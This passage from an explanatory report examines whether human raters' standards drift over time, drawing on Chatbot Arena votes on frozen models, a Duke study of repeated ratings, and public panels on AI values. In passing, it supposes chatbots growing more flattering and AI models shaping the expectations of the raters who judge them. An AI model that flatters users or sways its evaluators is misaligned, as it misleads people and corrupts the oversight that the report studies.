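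The evidence from releases of strong new models is also inconclusive. Rejections of frozen pairs rose by 5.0 points around the arrival of gpt-4o in May 2024 but fell by 1.3 points around the arrival of gpt-4-turbo a month earlier. The log doesn't record which models voters had used outside Arena, so only an experiment that controls people's contact with AI could test the explanation directly.

### Harder prompts

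Arena users choose their own prompts, and an unchanged model gives worse answers to harder ones. If prompts became harder, rejections would rise even if voters kept the same standard. This is the most serious alternative explanation because LMSYS published no prompt text with the log, so readers can't use it to check whether prompts became harder.

A language model had labeled each prompt in the log, marking, for example, whether it was specific, complex or creative, or required problem solving or expert knowledge. When Chen and colleagues controlled for these labels and for language, code and mathematics, the rise was still 1.63 points a month. When they also controlled for prompt length and number of turns, it was 1.57. The rise appeared in each of the seven most common languages, ranging from 1.52 points a month in Japanese to 3.75 in Korean.

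One model applied the same criteria to every prompt, which matters because standards can also shift when software does the labelling. When LMArena (2025), Chatbot Arena's later name, replaced its labelling model, it found far fewer prompts about following instructions because the new model was more selective. A researcher who combined labels from both models could have mistaken this for a change in what people asked.

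Broad labels may still miss gradual changes, since a request for a poem and a request for a poem in which every line starts with the next letter of the alphabet are both creative. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at English conversations with a single prompt and no code, mathematics, complexity or problem solving. In this group, the rise was 1.30 points a month, about a quarter less than the main figure. Some of the overall trend may come from harder prompts, but this group may also differ from the rest in its mix of models and in when people voted.

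They also calculated how strong the unmeasured features of prompts would have to be to explain the trend. The measured features account for only 2% of the variation in votes within pairs. If all features together accounted for 10%, and the hidden ones were as closely related to the trend as the measured ones, the rise would be 0.98 points a month. For the rise to disappear, all features together would have to account for 23%. That seems high, but nobody can check it without the text.

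The cleanest test would use the same prompts throughout. Among prompts the log marks as recurring very often, the rise is 1.61 points a month, but the standard error is 0.96, so the confidence interval includes zero. The mix of recurring prompts could also have changed.

### Changes behind the scenes

A company can change a frozen model's behaviour without changing its weights, by giving it a new hidden instruction or a shorter maximum answer length. Chen and colleagues looked for such changes by measuring the length of each model's answers. The length changed a great deal for some open models. Answers from chatglm-6b, for example, became about 23% shorter each month, while those from llama-3-70b-instruct became about 6% longer.

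Only 8 of the 40 models checked had a stable answer length. Among pairs of these models, rejections rose by 1.16 points a month, and by 0.97 if both were dated snapshots. Both figures are well below the main trend of 1.71, so changes in how companies ran the models may have contributed to that trend. But rejections of these more closely controlled pairs still rose by about 12 to 14 points a year. Answer length is only a partial check, because a new instruction can change a model's tone without changing how much it writes.

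LMSYS also edited the code for the voting page 56 times during the period, including 11 major changes. If a redesign had made the "both are bad" button more prominent, rejections should have jumped at that point. Chen and colleagues compared votes only within the periods between changes, so that such jumps couldn't affect the trend. Rejections rose by 2.61 points a month when the periods were divided at the major changes only, and by 1.03 points a month when they were divided at all 56.

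The estimated jumps at major changes averaged 1.6 points in size, the same as at 36 dates when no major change took place. Excluding the last week of the log, when traffic rose by about 30% and rejections rose sharply, the trend is 1.56 points a month.

The rise ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month across the 28 versions of the analysis in the main set of checks. All 28 versions show a rise, but its speed is uncertain by a factor of more than two.

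### Removing the shared drift

To test whether all models shared the drift, Chen and colleagues tried to predict each model's change from votes on the others. For each frozen model, they left out every battle it appeared in and used the remaining frozen pairs to estimate how much the rejection rate had risen by each month. They then subtracted this rise from that model's own rate.

They did this for 18 models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. Before the correction, rejections on a model's own pairs rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and the rise was significant for 17 of the 18. Someone tracking each model separately might have concluded that 17 had become worse. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

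Like rescoring stored transcripts, this correction can reveal an improvement that raw figures hide. But subtracting the same number of points from every model works only if the drift affects weak and strong models about equally, as it did on Arena. Voters rejected both answers in 20.4% of battles for the weakest third of model pairs and 14.5% for the strongest third, but the two rates rose by similar amounts, 1.63 and 1.75 points a month.

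The correction doesn't show why rejections rose. If everyone's prompts had become harder, rejections would also have risen for all models, and subtracting the shared rise would have removed that effect too. A company checking whether its product has improved may not mind, since it can ignore changes in both prompts and standards. For a researcher studying whether people's standards have changed, the result adds little to the tests of prompts. Frozen models answer new prompts each time, whereas stored answers would keep both the task and the response the same.

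Arena has used a frozen model for a different purpose, to set the zero point of its scale. LMArena explains that its leaderboard always gives mixtral-8x7b-instruct-v0.1 a score of 1,114 and scores every other model relative to it. The scale needs a fixed point because predicted results depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score wouldn't change them. If voters became twice as likely to reject both answers, Mixtral would still score 1,114, so the fixed score can't be used to tell whether people find the models acceptable.

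### Votes after August 2024

Later votes suggest that models improved faster than people's standards rose. *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026), a talk by an Arena employee, covers only battles between the top 25 models. Voters rejected both answers in about 17% to 20% of these battles before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The rate fell to about 12% after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, and then to about 9%.

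This differs from the flat overall rate between 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't contradict the rise for pairs of unchanged models, because the top 25 models in 2026 are not those of 2024. Voters could have kept raising their standards while models improved even faster, or they could have stopped raising them. Finding out would require repeating the comparison with unchanged models.

The improvement also varied by subject. In difficult software tasks, the rejection rate fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. It fell sharply in mathematics, but much less in creative writing, medicine, finance and law. In some categories it rose for a time. Gostev attributes these rises to higher expectations and harder prompts, not to worse models.

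Repeating the study on newer votes would take some care. LMArena released about 140,000 conversations with their full text in 2025, so a researcher could compare similar prompts more closely than before. But Stanford AIMS Lab notes that people almost never entered the same prompt for different pairs of models.

The voting process also changed in May 2025, when users became able to ask a follow-up question after a vote. The site then draws two new models and gives them the winning answer from the previous round. About 70% of the votes in the 2025 release were the first in a conversation. In the rest, people judged answers that built on another model's work. Google's Gemini models did worse in these later rounds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better, so a comparison with votes from 2024 should use only first votes.

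No one appears to have published a reply to Chen and colleagues or an independent reanalysis of their data yet. Since the log is public, other researchers can check the main result or try different assumptions about the prompts.

### From general quality to honesty and harm

Arena's voters weren't judging values. Someone who pressed "both are bad" may have found both answers dishonest, or may have wanted working code or a funnier joke, and the log doesn't record the reason. The label most closely related to values marks refusals. Leaving out battles with a refusal gives a rise of 1.60 points a month, so growing impatience with models that refuse to help can't explain much of the trend.

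Applying the result to a values panel is therefore an inference. In its favour, people who get used to better AI may well expect more honesty as well as more skill, and the experiment with research proposals showed that moral verdicts can shift even when the material stays the same. But Arena's voters are volunteers who enjoy comparing chatbots and probably try new models sooner than most people do, so their standards may rise faster. Unlike the raters in school surveys, they also have no written definition of a bad answer and are never retrained.

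The direction of drift could also differ between qualities. Better models give people a reason to expect better code, but not necessarily more candour. If popular chatbots became both more capable and more flattering, people might grow harsher about errors and more tolerant of flattery. A rejection rate for general quality would combine these changes, while a panel that scored only honesty might become more lenient over the same months.

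## Scientists who rated the same research idea twice

Chatbot Arena's frozen models kept answering new prompts, so voters rarely judged the same text twice. In a study first posted in November 2025, Zhang, Wang and Chen of Duke University had 63 researchers judge one unchanged text in two surveys, a median of 23 days apart. Between the surveys, the Duke team adjusted an AI system to fit the first round of scores. The unchanged text let them check whether the system had improved or the judges had become more generous.

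The participants came from six departments, ranging from computer science to sociology. Each survey contained seven research ideas in random order. GPT-4o wrote six of them to suit the participant's lab. The seventh was an anchor item that appeared in both surveys, a summary of a published paper by other people in a nearby field. All seven had the same format so that style wouldn't reveal the human idea.

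Participants scored each idea's overall quality from 0 to 10, then scored eight criteria, such as originality, clarity and ease of implementation, on three- or four-point scales. The 63 participants each gave nine scores to each of 14 ideas, for a total of 7,938 ratings. The case for drift in overall quality depends on only 126 of these, the overall scores for the repeated idea.

### How much one person's score can move

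The main measure of test-retest reliability in the study is the intraclass correlation:

ICC = B / (B + S + E)

B is the variance from lasting differences between participants' scores, S is the variance from a shift everyone shares, and E is the variance from individual inconsistency. The ICC for overall quality was 0.586, which is moderate under a widely used guideline by Koo and Li (0.5 to 0.75), summarised in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*.

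Different labs received different papers, so the lasting differences in ratings reflect the raters' generosity as well as the papers' quality. A participant who gave an 8 both times may have had a better paper than a colleague who gave two 5s, or may just be more generous. The figure therefore doesn't show how reliably scientists tell good ideas from bad ones.

This version of the ICC counts a shared shift as error. Another version, the consistency ICC, leaves S out of the formula. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend comparing the two, because a clearly larger consistency ICC suggests systematic change. The Duke figures imply a consistency ICC of about 0.592, almost the same as the first version. They also imply that lasting differences account for about 59% of the variance, individual inconsistency for 40% and a shared shift for 1%.

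So participants' scores changed mostly because of inconsistency, not drift. The 1% could still affect a panel's average, because averaging doesn't cancel out a shift that raters share.

The standard error of measurement, which is the typical random error in a single score, was 1.585 points. From this, researchers can calculate the minimal detectable change, the smallest change in one person's score that random error would rarely produce:

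1.96 × √2 × 1.585 = 4.4 points

The formula includes √2 because both scores contain error, and 1.96 sets the limit so that random error alone would exceed it only 5% of the time. So a scientist's score rising from 4 in the first survey to 8 in the second isn't clear evidence that their standard changed.

An average score varies much less than one person's score. *Measurement properties of the USER-Participation Restriction subscale and PROMIS® Ability to Participate*, a study of questionnaires for rehabilitation patients, divides the individual figure by the square root of the number of people to get the figure for a group. For 63 participants this gives 0.55 points. The average score for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, which is below that figure.

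A change can be too small to detect and still be large enough to matter. De Vet, Terwee and colleagues (2006) warn against confusing the smallest detectable change with the smallest important one in *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires*. In the Duke study, the AI-generated ideas scored only 0.29 points higher in the second survey, so a real shift of 0.44 in the judges' standards would more than explain that gain.

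### A rise that depends on a few people

If the scientists' standards had not shifted, a change of 0.44 or more in either direction would still appear in about one study in eight (P = 0.121). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.0, so the scientists may have become slightly stricter or a full point more generous.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the calculation after removing the participants whose scores for the repeated idea had changed most, using several cutoffs.

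| Participants removed | Average rise | P | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.121 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.226 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.064 | 0.74 |

The averages imply that the first person removed raised their score by about 9 points, and that the next two lowered theirs by about 5 each. The rise is significant at the 5% level only if the analyst removes exactly three people. In another analysis, which kept 57 participants after similar screening, the rise was 0.61. Screening also makes the remaining participants look more reliable, because it removes people for being inconsistent, so the full group's ICC of 0.59 is a fairer measure of reliability.

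Other results give little support to drift. Participants who waited longer between surveys didn't change their ratings significantly more, although steady drift would have had more time to build up. Scores didn't shift significantly on any of the eight criteria. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted for several other influences, including each participant's scores on the criteria, the remaining rise in the overall quality rating was 0.14 points (P = 0.48).

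The study is therefore good evidence that scientists are inconsistent but weak evidence that they drifted in one direction. The million or so Arena votes on unchanged models are much better evidence of direction, though the prompts changed over time.

### Subtracting the change in the repeated idea

GPT-4o wrote a pool of 100 ideas for each lab, and an AI evaluator picked six to show. For the first survey, the evaluator combined its scores on the eight criteria using weights the researchers chose by hand. The researchers then fitted the evaluator to the scores of 41 faculty members and had it pick again from the same pool for the second survey.

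The new selection scored 0.29 points higher. To correct this for any change in the judges, Zhang and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences:

corrected change = (AI₂ − AI₁) − (anchor₂ − anchor₁)

The rounded averages give a difference of −0.15 (0.29 − 0.44). Averaging the differences calculated for each participant gives −0.156, with a 95% interval from −0.766 to 0.454. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fitting the evaluator to a single round of judgments produced "transient rather than persistent" gains.

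That conclusion is too strong. The study didn't show a gain, but it didn't rule one out. The interval includes both the whole raw improvement of 0.29 and a decline more than twice as large. With this much uncertainty, the true gain would have to be about 0.85 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The study also couldn't show that a gain had faded, because participants scored the new selection only once.

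Most of the uncertainty in the corrected figure seems to come from the anchor. Each participant rated six AI ideas per survey but only one repeated idea, so random errors had less chance to cancel out in the anchor's score. The standard error is 0.28 points for the change in the anchor and 0.31 for the corrected figure. If errors in the anchor scores and the AI idea scores are independent, the anchor contributes about 86% of the corrected figure's variance.

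Subtracting a noisy anchor removes the shared shift but adds the anchor's random error, so it can make an estimate worse. If the errors are independent, the correction reduces the expected squared error only when the true shift is larger than 0.28 points. The observed shift was 0.44, but its interval includes zero, so it isn't clear that the correction helped. More anchors per person would lower the 0.28-point threshold.

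This correction, like the one with stored transcripts in the first section, assumes that ratings of all items shift equally. But participants had seen the anchor before, while many of the AI ideas in the second survey were new to them. An idea may seem clearer or more convincing on a second reading, much as repeated headlines seemed truer to content moderators. If familiarity alone raised the anchor's rating by 0.44 points, the correction would wrongly subtract 0.44 from the ratings of the new ideas. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out familiarity.

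They also found that the evaluator's predictions correlated less well with scores in the second survey, and took this as a sign that the judges' standards had changed. But they had fitted the evaluator to many of the first survey's scores, which gave it an advantage there. The second survey used the ideas that the evaluator rated highest. Its ratings of those ideas probably varied less, which would lower the correlation by itself.

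### Ideas that appeared in only one survey

Both selections came from the same pool, so the evaluator sometimes picked an idea twice. Those ideas can't be used to tell whether the second selection was better. When Zhang and colleagues compared only the ideas picked once, the raw gain was 0.57 points and the corrected gain was 0.12.

The corrected figure has changed from slightly negative to slightly positive. It is still small relative to a standard error of around 0.3, so it doesn't establish a gain, but it makes the claim that the gain disappeared harder to defend.

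The two raw figures also give some evidence about drift. Scores rose by 0.29 for all the AI ideas together and by 0.57 for those without overlap. If both averages give participants roughly equal weight, scores for the ideas that participants saw twice must have risen by less than 0.29, and may have fallen. Those ideas were unchanged, like the anchor, so they cast some doubt on a general rise of 0.44. Analysing them as extra anchors would have made better use of the data.

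### Stable priorities, unstable scores

To find out whether the scientists' priorities had changed, Zhang and colleagues modelled overall quality as a weighted sum of the criteria and let the weights differ between surveys:

overall = baseline + Σ (wₖ + δₖ × survey) × criterionₖ

Here "survey" is 0 for the first survey and 1 for the second, wₖ is the weight of criterion k in the first survey, and δₖ is the change in that weight from the first survey to the second. None of the eight changes was significant, and the smallest P value after correction for multiple tests was 0.212.

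Participants still scored some of the criteria very inconsistently. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.60 for originality but only 0.29 for clarity. A scientist could give clarity the same importance both times and still be inconsistent in rating how clear an idea was.

The same could happen on a values panel. Suppose a rater always weights honesty at 70% and tact at 30%. They first score a reply 6 for honesty and 8 for tact, or 6.6 overall. A month later they score the same reply 8 and 7, or 7.7 overall. The overall score has risen by 1.1 points, though the rater's priorities haven't changed. A company that asked its raters only what they value would find no change, and might wrongly conclude that it could compare their scores across releases.

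The evidence for stable weights has limits. Any changes may have been too small for the study to detect. The model also estimated one set of weights for the whole group, so if some participants came to care more about originality and others less, the average weight could stay the same.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial pairs, participants departed from their own usual choice about 10% to 18% of the time. On pairs where almost everyone agreed, the 82 participants in the second experiment did so at most 1% of the time. Having raters choose between two items therefore doesn't make them consistent when the choice is hard.

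In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. For each session, Keswani and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to eight facts about the patients, such as their number of children and the years of life they would gain. For some people, these weights changed considerably between sessions.

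Part of that change must be estimation error, because each set of weights comes from only 60 choices. The study's measure of cumulative change also adds up squared differences, so it can only grow from session to session. Models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart, which is better evidence of real change, because estimation error alone should be about as large after one day as after ten. But the correlation with time was only −0.12, so the effect is small.

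Many participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that you can't tell which from the choices alone, although a developer would want to ignore a change caused by tiredness and respect one that came from clearer priorities.

None of these participants judged an AI model's conduct, and a few weeks is short compared with the time between some releases. But if a values panel gives separate scores for honesty and tact as well as an overall score, a company can tell whether a rater now finds the same reply more honest or now cares less about honesty.

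## Public panels that judge the values of AI models

Since 2023, AI companies and research groups have asked more than 25,000 people how AI models should behave. Some judged particular answers, while others voted on principles or described their attitudes to AI. Only repeated judgments of the same answers can show rater drift directly, and these panels provide very few.

### Ranking answers, voting on principles

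*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes PRISM, a panel of 1,500 people born in 75 countries and recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Each person was asked to hold six conversations with AI models, including two about the person's own values and two about something controversial. Up to four models replied to the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people wouldn't base their scores on earlier ones.

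No model was the favourite of a majority, and even the most popular one among American participants was the favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others. Rankings also depended on who took part. Compared with the overall ranking, llama-7b fell seven places among participants from Asia, and mistral-7b rose seven places among those from Africa. A company that changed the mix of countries on its panel could therefore change its models' ranking even if no rater had drifted. Small panels also add noise, since random samples of 100 people barely separated the ten best models.

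For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four prepared answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, whereas PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts. OpenAI also had an AI model rank the answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time, but less often on political or sexual content.

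If the figure rose to 85% in a later study, the cause could be a change in the public, the rules or the AI that interprets them. OpenAI says that the result depends on which AI does the ranking, and that its methods don't yet capture how principles change over time.

Meta ran a larger survey with fixed answers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India 20 prompts each from a set of 60. Participants picked the best of four answers, three of which the researchers had chosen to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. When 21 AI models answered the same prompts in English, the values in their answers matched only 41% of participants' preferences.

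The same team then paid 3,603 people to make 233,319 comparisons for a dataset called Community Alignment. At least ten people judged the same answers for each of 2,582 prompts, and participants explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. Those explanations could one day help show whether people's reasons had changed as well as their verdicts.

Other panels never saw an answer. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to vote on principles for a chatbot. Participants could agree, disagree or pass, and could propose principles of their own. The researchers divided the voters into two groups by their pattern of votes and scored each principle as

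consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

An idea with support from 90% of one group and 80% of the other scores 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. The researchers chose that cutoff afterward to let in 95 ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own list of principles. If everyone later became more willing to agree, a repeat could select the same 95 ideas with a higher cutoff, so the list wouldn't reveal the shift.

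Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's own. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine areas tested. Separate paid raters compared the two models' answers, and their ratings showed no significant difference in helpfulness.

The study also excluded people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family. As more people hear about AI, a wider part of the public will pass this screening question. The panel's makeup would then change even though the recruitment rule stayed the same.

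The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, which surveys about 1,000 people from some 70 countries every two months. According to the *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 55% of participants trust AI chatbots but only about 34% trust the companies that make them. Participants judge the AI they know from daily life, so a change in their trust could come from a change in the chatbots.

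Newer projects cover a wider range of subjects. In November 2025, Stanford brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents. *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of its 2025 work, describes how about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives produced 107 criteria for judging political bias in AI. It also describes a project in India with more than 100,000 human evaluations across 11 languages.

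### One answer that people saw twice

OpenAI's panel came closest to a test of drift. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the panel's data to find which values lay behind people's rankings. Participants had rated criteria for a good answer, such as giving both sides of an argument, from −10 to 10. In a follow-up study, 685 of them returned and 297 new people joined. For each prompt, both groups ranked the answer that the first panel had liked best against two AI rewrites of it. The returning participants saw only prompts they had judged before.

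They therefore judged an unchanged answer twice, but its rank can't show whether their standards had changed. They first ranked it against three other answers and then against two attempts to improve it, so it could drop from first to third because the rewrites were better. It was also included in the follow-up because it had ranked first, perhaps partly by luck, so it would tend to do worse the second time even if the raters' standards stayed the same. Ranking the original four answers again would have avoided both problems.

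| Panel | Did the same people return? | Did they judge the same items again? | Did the model stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | No, one round | No, people wrote their own prompts | Live models, but the dataset keeps their answers |
| Collective Constitutional AI | No, one round | No | The public voted on principles, not on a model |
| OpenAI, with CoVal follow-up | Yes, 685 people | One answer per prompt, with new rivals | Yes, stored answers |
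| Meta's five-country survey | No, one round | Not yet | Yes, stored answers |
| Community Alignment | No, one round | Different people judged the same answers | Yes, stored answers |
| Global Dialogues | New sample each round | Some questions, but no fixed answers | No |

None of these panels has judged fixed answers repeatedly over several years, so none can measure long-term drift. Meta's survey would be the easiest to repeat, because its researchers published all 60 prompts with their answers. If they divided the sample evenly, about 1,000 people in each country saw each prompt. If 30% of them chose a particular answer, a second survey of the same size could measure the change in that share to within about 4 percentage points. It would show changes in preference, such as a move from religious to secular answers, but not whether people had become harsher about all four answers to a prompt.

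Future panels will also need a record of models' past answers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends asking AI models questions daily or weekly and keeping the responses, so that researchers can discover changes that companies haven't announced. Later panels could judge old answers from the same archive.

### Attitudes to AI are moving

Surveys of attitudes toward AI go back further than panels that judge model answers. The AIMS survey has measured Americans' views on the moral status of AI since 2021. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues compare its first two waves, in which different people answered the same questions. The average rating of the extent to which AI has feelings rose from 33.7 to 36.5 out of 100. The share who thought that some AI was already sentient (capable of experience) didn't change significantly.

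Support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. With roughly a thousand people per wave, chance could produce a four-point change between two waves but is unlikely to explain the eight-point rise over the whole period. The questions also stayed nearly the same; the Sentience Institute, which runs AIMS, reports only one minor wording change between 2021 and 2023.

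The 2024 wave also shows how much the results depend on recruitment. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) gave the survey to 1,099 people recruited through the usual source, the polling firm Ipsos and its partners, and 1,510 people recruited through Prolific. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions, even after weighting to match the census. If AIMS had switched to Prolific that year, it would have reported that support for the ban fell from 62% to 57% instead of rising to 66%.

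Correcting for people's backgrounds would have removed little of the gap in moral concern for AI, because age, politics, experience with AI and the other characteristics in the analysis explained only 4.3% of it. PRISM and Global Dialogues both recruit through Prolific, so their participants may differ from the wider public in ways that ordinary weighting doesn't remove. These differences would matter less for a trend if Prolific's pool stayed the same, but people join and leave it.

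Wording can have an even larger effect. Research director Agnew reports that 37% of Global Dialogues participants thought AI could make better decisions for them than their "government representatives". The project's review of 2025 gives 58% for a question about "local elected representatives". The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that agreement rose only slightly from round to round, so the 21-point gap probably comes from the wording or the way the project counted answers. The slight rises are weak evidence of a real change in opinion, because with 1,000 people in each round, chance alone can move a result by about 4 points.

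Public attitudes to AI can also become more favourable. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford HAI draws on Ipsos surveys in 30 countries. In many of these countries, a larger share of people agreed in 2025 than in 2022 that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. People can become more optimistic about AI in general while growing more worried about sentient AI, so an evaluator can't correct a panel's scores using a single "attitude to AI".

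### From an attitude to a rating

A changed attitude may have little effect on how people rate a fixed answer. Suppose a chatbot tells a user, "I feel sad when you leave", and raters score the reply's honesty from 0 to 10. Under the strongest link between belief and rating that the scales allow, people who are certain that AI has feelings would give it a 10, people who are certain it doesn't would give it a 0, and the rest would fall on a straight line between them. The rise of 2.8 points in AIMS would then raise the average rating by only 0.28 points. A more realistic link would produce a smaller effect.

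In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between what participants said they valued before talking to the models and their judgments afterwards. Before the conversations, participants said how important they found qualities such as factual accuracy, creativity and safety. After each conversation, they said how well their favourite model had done on these qualities and how much each had influenced their choice. The researchers suggest that the subject of the conversation, the model or the design of the task may have weakened the correlations.

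Ratings can also change without a change in attitudes. A person may have always believed that chatbots have no feelings, but only recently learned that some users become attached to chatbots that claim to have them. That person might now give a reply that makes this claim a lower rating than before, because it seems harmful as well as false. An attitude survey with questions only about sentience would miss the change.

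### Dropouts, practice and help from AI

About a third of OpenAI's original participants didn't take part in the follow-up. As with the practitioners in Ontario, those who returned may have differed from those who didn't. Comparing each person only with their own earlier scores stops the dropouts from shifting the average, but the result then applies only to people willing to come back.

New recruits can differ from the panelists they replace. OpenAI's new recruits came from 31 countries and its original panel from 19, so a difference between the two groups' judgments could reflect nationality as easily as experience with the task.

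Keeping the same people can also skew the results, because taking part in one round can change how they answer in the next. Survey researchers call this panel conditioning. Someone asked in March whether a chatbot could be conscious might start to notice articles on the subject and give a different answer in May. The public as a whole hasn't been prompted in this way. AIMS avoids the problem by excluding earlier participants, but its researchers then can't track how any individual's views change.

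Raters can also gain practice within a single study. The typical Community Alignment participant completed 26 conversations after a training phase, compared with 6 for PRISM. By the end, Community Alignment participants may have judged chatbots more like professional raters than like ordinary users.

The Collective Intelligence Project planned to introduce longitudinal panels, which follow the same people, in 2026. Comparing returning participants with first-timers in the same round would give some idea of how much practice matters, though people who choose to return may have been different from the start. The project would also have to count individuals carefully. One of its accounts of 2025 reports over 10,000 participants in six rounds and the other reports more than 6,000 people in seven, so readers can't tell from them how many people took part more than once.

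Participants may also use AI to complete the task. In the 2025 Global Dialogues, three quarters of employees said their employer expected them to use AI at least weekly, so many people who rate answers for pay may already use it for other tasks. Kirk and colleagues discouraged AI-written responses in PRISM. Zhang and colleagues at Meta used attention tests and had people check the written explanations. Such checks should catch careless participants, but a chatbot can write a plausible explanation, and a bot that only ranks answers doesn't have to write anything.

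If a share u of the panel copies an AI's verdicts, the average score becomes

(1 − u) × human average + u × AI's score

Suppose people would give an answer a 6 and the AI would give it an 8. If the share of ratings copied from the AI grows from 5% to 30%, the average rises from 6.1 to 6.6 without any change in people's standards. Updating the AI could then move the average again. A 2025 experiment by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, in which crowdworkers saw GPT-4's suggestions, shows that people can copy heavily even when they make the final decision. But the crowdworkers were given those suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how many people on public panels seek AI's help on their own.

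### Should a model answer to the old standard or the new one?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it has feelings. A 2023 release replies that it is an AI and has none, while a later release replies that it doesn't know. If raters in 2026 prefer the second answer, an evaluator has to decide whether to judge the later release by the 2026 raters' standard or the 2023 standard.

Even in 2023, phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered a reply's score in PRISM, though less than a refusal to answer did. But the score measured overall quality, so people may have found these phrases tiresome and still thought them honest.

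People could change their views on the right answer for good reasons. If researchers found that a model's statements about its inner states were unreliable, people might reasonably see a confident denial as overclaiming. But people who hear evidence of harm may want chatbots to deny feelings more firmly. In Global Dialogues, 13.7% of participants said they knew someone who had had deeply concerning or reality-distorting experiences with AI.

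Views could also shift because people have grown attached to their chatbots. Two thirds of Global Dialogues participants used AI for emotional support at least monthly, and more than a third (36.3%) had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. That question combined two experiences, and people can feel understood by an AI without believing it is conscious, so the figure doesn't establish Agnew's reading that a third of people have considered that AI might be conscious. Participants also found statements of empathy the least convincing sign that an AI was conscious. People may therefore like it when an AI claims to have feelings without believing the claim, and a panel that scored answers for general quality could still give those answers higher scores.

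In the invented scores below, the average rating at each release barely changes, from 7.0 to 7.2.

| | 2023 release: "I have no feelings" | Later release: "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 standard | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Current standard | 5.8 | 7.2 |

By the 2023 standard, the later release is 1.5 points worse. By the current one, it is 1.4 points better.

A fixed standard lets a developer see the effects of its changes to the model, and makes it harder to produce apparent progress by changing the standard. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI reported that its models followed the Model Spec much better than its best system had the previous May. It said that some of the difference might come from updates to the policy, but believed that most came from better models. Scoring both systems against both versions of the policy would have shown how much each contributed.

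Another reason to keep an old standard is that AI models can influence the people who judge them. Glickman and Sharot's experiments showed that people can absorb a bias from AI and apply it to new cases. If a popular chatbot claimed to care about its users, and users came to expect this, raters using a current standard would give the chatbot a higher score because it had changed their expectations, while raters using the 2023 standard would score the claim as they did before.

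One argument for letting a panel's standards change is that the people who use a model today have to live with its answers. If they have learned that a kind of reply does harm, a panel that still approves it by the standard of 2023 is measuring the wrong thing, even if it does so consistently. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as an evolving document that it revises as it learns from real use and public feedback. Anyone who thinks those revisions are improvements has reason to want evaluators to take them into account.

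Public panels also raise the question of who has the right to decide. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, describes the public vote on Anthropic's principles as a kind of majority rule. Requiring support from both groups of voters limits the majority's power, but only over people who voted. If Anthropic kept their list for ten years, their votes would override the views of a public that had since reconsidered. This objection is stronger if governments use such panels to choose models.

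The AI Frontiers article *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* proposes that officials favour models whose decisions and reasoning most resemble those of a representative public panel. The panel's verdicts would need to be renewed for it to keep representing the public.

These arguments support different uses of the scores. A developer needs the top row of the table to tell whether training made a model more candid, while a regulator needs the bottom row to tell whether the model is acceptable now. Publishing both rows costs more, but it stops a company from reporting only the row that looks better, and the gap between them shows how much the public's judgments have changed.

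Deliberation offers a partial test of whether the public moved for good reasons, which the gap doesn't show. In a forum run with Meta, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) surveyed 1,545 people before and after they discussed how AI chatbots should behave, and compared them with a control group of 1,108. Beforehand, people who had never used ChatGPT were much less willing than users to let chatbots be offensive. After the discussions, differences between users and non-users had generally narrowed because both groups had moved towards each other.

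An evaluator could likewise give raters the best arguments on each side of the answer about feelings and ask them to judge it again. If they no longer preferred "I don't know", their earlier preference would look more like habit than conviction. If they still preferred it, the case for making it the new standard would be stronger. The organisers' choice of arguments could still sway the result, which is why Stanford had academics and non-profits check the briefing materials for its 2025 forum.

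## How to keep a panel comparable across years

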